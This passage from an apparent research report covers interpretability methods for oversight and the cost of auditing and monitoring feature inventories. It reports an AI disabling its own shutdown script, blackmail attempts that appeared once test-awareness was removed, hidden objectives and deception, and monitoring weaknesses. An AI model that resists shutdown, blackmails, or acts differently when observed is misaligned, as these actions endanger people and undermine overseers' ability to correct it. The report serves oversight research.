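This resembles an SAE's reconstruction error, with text in place of features. This formula doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude. In early trials without this step, the error sometimes fell while the text turned into gibberish. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activity.

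An NLA's descriptions can express ideas that would be hard to find in a list of features. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it began to answer. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

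Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in 16 tests. For each of the model's responses, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the response if any description showed awareness of a test. In 10 tests, they counted more than 5% of responses. In seven of those 10, the model never said in its own words that it might be in a test. This share rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic.

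These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises one. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and errors were independent, a response with 50 descriptions would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. At 1% per description, that would rise to almost 40%. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. It can also miss cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

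NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. An investigator can do this for selected passages, but a company could hardly do it for all of a model's conversations.

### Reading the words a model is likely to use

The *Jacobian lens* is much cheaper. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in July, uses it to find which words a model's activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activity *h* at one token *t* would affect the final layer at that token and every later one, *t′*. They average the results over a thousand texts:

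$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_t}\right]$$

Multiplying the activity by this table of effects, *J*, converts it into the form the final layer uses. The model's own output weights can then score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

A toy example has two numbers in each layer. At the final layer, a large first number makes the model say "legs" and a large second number makes it say "spider". In the middle of the model the two are reversed, so the activity (3, 1) means mostly "spider":

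$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This correction makes "spider" score highest in the middle layer, instead of "legs". In a real example on Neuronpedia, a model answers how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens shows "spiders", although the question doesn't mention them. The site offers ready-made lenses for 36 models.

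The lens does have a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, but nobody has to label it because every direction already belongs to a word. An overseer can therefore start with a very short selection. In the blackmail test, an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Gurnee and colleagues looked at the 20 highest-ranked words at each point in six versions of the scenario, and chose 28 words and fragments that clearly marked it as artificial, such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". They then removed those 28 directions from Sonnet 4.5's activity:

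| | Unchanged | 28 directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that call the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This is good evidence that a short list can reveal behaviour that an ordinary test misses. But Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to tell whether such a change in behaviour comes from lower evaluation awareness or from side effects of the intervention.

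On the model with the hidden objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of a response, even for a simple multiplication question. Neither word appeared in the list for a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers already knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would see them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "bot", and might not realise they mattered.

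The lens also has trouble with concepts that take more than one token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as two separate words. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) extend the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They have the model propose longer phrases that begin with the highest-ranked tokens, then score each phrase against the original activity. They tested this on 2,400 sentences that required an unstated concept. In one, the model had to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, which meant getting from "black hole" to "event horizon".

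On average across five models, the Jacobian lens placed the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of the sentences, and a related lens raised this to 54.5%. A method that used a list of phrases prepared in advance reached 21.7%. When Gong and colleagues supplied the correct phrase as a candidate, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time, so most of the failures came from not proposing the concept. Generating candidates as needed removes the fixed list, but the right concept still has to be among the candidates generated.

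### Auditing a description written for one occasion

When a curator corrects a label in an inventory, everyone who uses that feature benefits. An NLA's description applies only to one token in one conversation, and correcting it doesn't change the verbalizer's later output. Even the same activity can produce different text, because the verbalizer's wording is partly random.

Auditors can check some of the text against the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details, though most were related to the subject. For example, the NLA named a source for a passage about Korean historical records that wasn't in the passage. Broad statements about the subject were more reliable than names and quotations. Claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. But auditors have no passage to check for the claims that matter most for safety, such as that the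 model is trying to mislead a grader.

The reconstructor provides a weak test of whether a claim is true. If a claim describes something in the activity, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims did worsen it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to rely on for individual claims. The researchers also checked the text for hidden codes by paraphrasing it, translating it into French and shuffling its points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

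A harder problem is that the verbalizer is itself a language model and can draw its own conclusions. An SAE feature or a probe performs a simple calculation on the original model's activity that an auditor can repeat exactly. A verbalizer might infer deception from other clues in the activity even if the original model had made no such inference. The researchers therefore recommend using NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to test them.

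Coverage is also harder to report with an NLA than with an inventory, which lets an auditor list the features the audit covered. An auditor with an NLA can report which tokens and layers the NLA described, but not which concepts it was able to mention. The choice of layer alone can change what an NLA mentions. In the hidden-objective model, NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

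An evaluator could still test the descriptions much as detection scoring tests labels, using conversations with and without a known concept. This would measure the verbalizer's recall and false-alarm rate for that concept. But someone would have to repeat the test for every important concept and every new version of the verbalizer, so oversight would still need a list of concepts to test.

### Is a full account still worth pursuing?

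Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a model works. In December 2025 it announced that it had turned to problems with measurable results, such as finding a planted goal or stopping a particular behaviour, and that it would try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it learned too little from reducing their reconstruction error, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

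One of its examples needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

That approach depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team has also turned to nearer-term work, but these findings make it more urgent to read models' internal activity by some method.

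Google DeepMind calls the ambitious approach, full reverse-engineering, one bet among several and wants to judge it by the same practical results. Cammarata's argument that neurons are mostly understandable gives supporters of that approach new hope, although it wasn't written as a reply to Google DeepMind. Summarizing Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) suggests that if neurons are mostly clean, understanding a whole network may be far easier than researchers had assumed, but stresses that this is a working hypothesis.

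The main argument for a full account is that a short list covers only the dangers someone thought to include. Practical tests have the same weakness, because researchers can only plant problems they have imagined. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this weakness, noting that a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do perfectly on a test and still fail to detect strategic deception.

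Methods that generate descriptions reduce this risk but don't remove it. An NLA can mention a danger that isn't on anyone's list, but it may be unable to describe some of what the model represents. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model might be unable to name a *backdoor*, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, even though other methods can detect it. Gurnee and colleagues caution that well-practised behaviour may bypass the representations that their lens reads. Those representations account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

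A complete inventory would help find unknown dangers, but existing SAEs don't provide one. They miss rare concepts, and in the hidden-objective test they missed the concept that mattered. Adding labels makes an inventory easier to search but not more complete. To find unknown dangers, it would make more sense to put some of that effort into methods that fail in different ways, such as an SAE, an NLA and a search of the training data, and to investigate anything that only one of them finds.

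Overseers can also measure how much a short list leaves out. Zafeiriou and colleagues' removal test does this for cancer grades, and a similar test could switch off every feature on a list of known causes of some bad behaviour. If the behaviour continues, the list is probably incomplete, or the model can produce the behaviour in another way. In either case, the overseer has reason to keep looking. But the test needs an example of the behaviour, so it can't reveal a danger that has never appeared.

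## A worked estimate for auditing ten million features

Suppose a company wants to audit an inventory of ten million live features, slightly fewer than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet has. The cost depends on these inputs, several of which are guesses:

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Human time to check a label | 2 minutes | Assumed |
| Working year | 2,000 hours | Assumed |
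| Cost of a reviewer | $50 an hour | Assumed |
| Tokens to write a label | 2,000 in, 50 out | Assumed, though 1,280 are the example passages in a published method |
| Tokens to score a label by detection and fuzzing | 36,600 in, 489 out | Estimated by Paulo and colleagues |
| Labels that look doubtful after scoring | 5% | Assumed |
| Error rate in suspicious groups and elsewhere | 15.4% and 8.8% | Measured, but in SNOMED CT |
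| Features in suspicious groups | 20% | Assumed |
| Features that a monitor watches | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Traffic | 1 billion tokens a day | Assumed |
| Wrong activations per watched feature | 1 per million tokens | Assumed |

### Estimating the overall error rate

The cheapest task is to estimate what share of the labels are wrong. The number of randomly chosen labels that reviewers need to check is

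$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

Here *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, *d* is the margin of error, and *p* is the expected error rate. Setting *p* to 0.5 gives the largest sample that could be needed. The size of the inventory doesn't appear in the formula, and correcting for it changes the sample size by less than one check. Hao and colleagues give the same figure of 384 for SNOMED CT's 370,014 concepts.

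At two minutes each, 384 checks take about 13 hours. If reviewers find 77 wrong labels, the error rate is probably between 16% and 24%, which means 1.6 to 2.4 million wrong labels. The sample doesn't show which ones they are. Narrowing the margin from five points to one takes 25 times as many checks, or 320 hours.

Mistakes by the reviewers can matter more than the size of the sample. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid online workers to say whether images contained a given concept, and the workers were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and reviewers misjudge 13% of labels of either kind. They would then report an error rate of

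$$0.10 \times 0.87 + 0.90 \times 0.13 \approx 20\%$$

This is twice the true rate, and a larger sample would reduce the random error but not the bias. Trained reviewers probably do better. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators independently judged whether 40 feature descriptions were plausible, and agreed on 92.5% of them.

### Checking every label by hand

Ten million checks at two minutes each take about 333,000 hours, or 167 working years, and cost nearly $17 million. The time per check is the most important guess here. Three studies timed people on similar tasks:

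| Task | Minutes per item | Hours for ten million | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding short clinical texts in SNOMED CT, with AI help | 0.72 | 120,000 | 60 |
| Classifying how well features are explained | 0.78 | 131,000 | 65 |
| Coding short clinical texts in SNOMED CT, unaided | 1.57 | 262,000 | 131 |
| Assumed label check | 2 | 333,000 | 167 |
| Mapping hospital terms to SNOMED CT, with a mapping tool | 2.4 | 400,000 | 200 |
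| Mapping hospital terms to SNOMED CT, without the tool | 10 | 1,667,000 | 833 |

The fastest and third-fastest times come from *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The texts in that study had a median length of two words, whereas someone checking a feature has to read several passages. The two slowest times come from *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*.

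One reading per label may not be enough. If two people read every label, disagree on 7.5% of them, and pass those to a third person, the total rises to about 692,000 hours.

The feature times come from *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested a way to avoid most of this reading. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy activation". Each made between 138 and 168 judgements, which software extended to an inventory of 16,384 features. If every further 16,384 features needed another two hours, ten million would take about 1,220 hours, less than one working year. But software judged most of those features, so someone would still have to check a random sample of its decisions. A sample of 384 would again be enough for a margin of five points.

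### Using language models for most of the work

Language models can write and score all ten million labels for much less. The table uses prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, with the GPT-6 Luna price taken from a version published before GPT-6.2's release. Scoring prompts repeat the same instructions, and OpenAI charges much less for cached text.

| Model | Price per million tokens, in and out | Writing labels | Scoring, no caching | Scoring, with caching |
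|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $2,250 | $39,000 | $16,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | $45,000 | $781,000 | $285,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | $180,000 | $3.1 million | $1.1 million |

These figures assume that the models answer without reasoning first. If Sol wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each label, writing the labels would cost $145,000 instead of $45,000. The figures also leave out the cost of finding example texts. By the frequency rule, an inventory of this size would include many concepts that appear about once in ten million tokens. For each of these concepts, finding 40 examples to write the label and another 100 to score it would mean running the model on about 1.4 billion tokens.

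Some evidence suggests that models can replace human annotators here. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and three human annotators predicted which texts would activate 30 features, and the model's predictions matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time. The resulting scores agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.74.

A high score may be weak evidence that a label is accurate. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. Most activating passages had their strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the label, was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the tests had marked, and found no sign that the language models used this shortcut. Auditors can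 guard against it by cutting the passages at random points and scoring some features with another feature's label. If the wrong labels score nearly as well as the right ones, the test isn't measuring the labels.

Scores also depend on which examples the test uses. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the same features with newly drawn examples. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that scores depend only on the feature, and values below 0.5 are poor. Detection had a reliability of 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on another. The features that scored highest in one draw were often not the highest in the next, so a list of doubtful labels would probably change too.

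Averaging several draws helps. If the errors in different draws are independent, the average of *k* scores with reliability *r* has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Reaching 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues call good, would take 14 draws for the first model and 40 for the second. One round of detection with Luna and caching costs about $7,500, so the total would be roughly $105,000 for the first model and $300,000 for the second. Having people check every label would cost far more.

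People would then check the labels that still look doubtful, and the cost depends mostly on how many there are:

| Doubtful labels | Number | Hours | Working years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 3,300 | 1.7 | $170,000 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 16,700 | 8.3 | $830,000 |
| 50% | 5 million | 167,000 | 83 | $8.3 million |

The last row may be the most realistic for existing inventories, because the software in Kim and colleagues' study classed only 45% to 51% of features as well explained, based on experts' judgements. Many of the others may be noisy features that no label would fit. A company could save most of the reviewing time by marking these "no reliable label" instead of trying to repair their labels.

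### Starting with suspicious groups

Halper and colleagues report error rates of 15.4% in small groups of SNOMED CT procedures and 8.8% in large ones. Nobody has tested whether features show the same contrast. If they did, and 20% of the features belonged to small groups, the overall error rate would be 10.1%.

With time for 100,000 checks, reviewers would find about 15,400 errors in the suspicious groups, compared with 10,100 in a random sample. Each error would take 13 minutes to find instead of 20. This is a useful gain, but even if reviewers spent 33 working years reading all two million suspicious labels, they would find only 308,000 errors. Another 704,000, or 70% of the total, would remain in the unread groups.

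Checking suspicious groups first helps less if they contain most of the features. In the NCI Thesaurus, such groups held 81% of the tumour concepts. If they held the same share of features, checking them first would find only 9% more errors than checking at random.

### Rare and dangerous features

A random sample is a poor way to check the features that matter most for safety. Suppose 100 of the ten million features represent serious dangers. A random sample of 384 has a 0.4% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, reviewers would need to check about 295,000 labels. If all 100 labels were wrong, they would add only a thousandth of a percentage point to the overall error rate.

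The same problem affects the texts or images used to test a single label. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a small random sample will probably contain no examples of a rare concept. They used a cheap model to estimate which images contained the concept, showed people those images more often, and then gave each one less weight to correct for the oversampling. This cut the cost about 30-fold, and a better way of combining several people's answers cut it by another factor of five. Together, these changes reduced the cost of testing one label on an image model from about $600 to $4. At that price, testing 1,000 labels would cost $4,000, and testing ten million would cost $40 million.

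An auditor can build a short list of features by searching the labels and by recording which features activate on known examples of dangerous behaviour. Reading the labels of 1,000 such features takes only 33 hours.

### Testing the short list

Even an accurately labelled feature can miss its own concept, so an auditor also needs to test each one on texts that contain the concept. If the feature misses a share *p* of such texts, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the *rule of three*:

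$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a feature passes 3,000 tests without a miss, its miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. One miss raises the limit to about 0.16%.

Bad features fail much sooner. A feature that misses half of its concept's examples has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests, so auditors should start with a few tests per feature and run the full 3,000 only on those that pass.

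Testing all 1,000 features in full takes three million texts. Checking by hand that each text contains the concept would take 100,000 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra could check the texts for about $14,000, assuming 500 tokens per text and 20 per answer. People would then check a sample of its answers.

The tests must also be independent. If a language model produces 3,000 texts by rewording 30 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would put the limit near 10%. The result also applies only to texts like those tested. An AI system that hides its intentions in an unfamiliar way might not activate the feature.

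### Finding duplicates

Comparing every feature with every other one means comparing

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000 \times 9{,}999{,}999}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{13}$$

pairs. A computer can compare that many directions, since each comparison is simple arithmetic. Having a language model read the two labels in every pair is another matter. At 100 tokens per pair, even GPT-6 Luna would cost about $500 million.

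*Nearest-neighbour search* avoids most of these comparisons. One common method sorts the features into groups with similar directions and compares each feature only with members of the closest groups. With 3,000 groups of about 3,300 features, the program compares each feature with the centres of all 3,000 groups and then with the roughly 33,000 features in the ten closest groups, for a total of about 36,000 comparisons instead of ten million. The search can miss a close neighbour that falls just inside a skipped group, but checking more groups makes this less likely.

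Keeping the eight nearest neighbours of each feature leaves at most 80 million pairs. At 200 tokens per pair, Luna could compare their labels for about $1,800. If 1% of the comparisons were inconclusive, people would need another 27,000 hours to decide those cases, so the human judgements would again cost far more than the computing.

Doubling the inventory quadruples the number of possible pairs but only doubles the number of neighbours to review. However, two features can have the same meaning but different directions, especially if they come from different layers. To find such pairs, the company would also have to search for similar labels or for features that activate on the same texts.

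### False alarms

Live monitoring has a cost that recurs every day. With 1,000 watched features, a billion tokens a day, and one wrong activation per million tokens for each feature, the number of false alarms is

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ a day}$$

This assumes fairly accurate features. A feature that activates once per 10,000 tokens would meet the assumption only if 99% of its activations were correct.

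Reviewing a million alarms a day at two minutes each would take 33,000 hours, or more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If conversations average 2,000 tokens and false alarms occur at random, about 86% of conversations would have at least one. In practice the false alarms would probably cluster, because one discussion of a crime novel could set off the same feature many times. Combining alarms from the same conversation would then save a lot of work.

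The result is proportional to each input. Watching 20 features instead of 1,000 gives 20,000 false alarms a day. Keeping all 1,000 features but reducing wrong activations to one per billion tokens gives 1,000 false alarms a day, which four reviewers could handle. By the rule of three, showing that a single feature is this accurate would take three billion tokens without a wrong activation, or three days of traffic.

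If the monitor raised an alarm only when two features activated on the same token, a million false alarms would fall to about 500, assuming the features' errors were independent. Related features often activate wrongly on the same tokens, so the real number would be higher. The monitor would also miss cases that activate only one of the two features.

A language model could also screen the alarms before people see them. If it dismissed 99% of the false ones, 10,000 would remain, enough to occupy about 42 reviewers. But Luna could read the whole day's traffic for about $100, and GPT-6.2 Sol could do so for about $2,000, excluding the cost of generating their answers. Feature alarms are therefore most useful for problems that a model reading the text would miss.

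### What makes each task more expensive

| Task | Grows with the inventory | Grows with the short list | Grows with traffic | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall error rate | No | No | No | 13 hours |
| Write and score every label once, with caching | Yes | No | No | $18,000 with Luna, $1.3 million with Astra |
| Check every label by hand | Yes | No | No | 333,000 hours |
| Check doubtful labels by hand | Yes | No | No | 16,700 hours if 5% are doubtful |
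| Compare each feature's nearest neighbours | Yes | No | No | $1,800 and 27,000 hours |
| Read the labels of 1,000 safety-relevant features | No | Yes | No | 33 hours |
| Test each of those features on 3,000 texts | No | Yes | No | $14,000, plus human spot checks |
| Review false alarms by hand | No | Yes | Yes | 33,000 hours a day |
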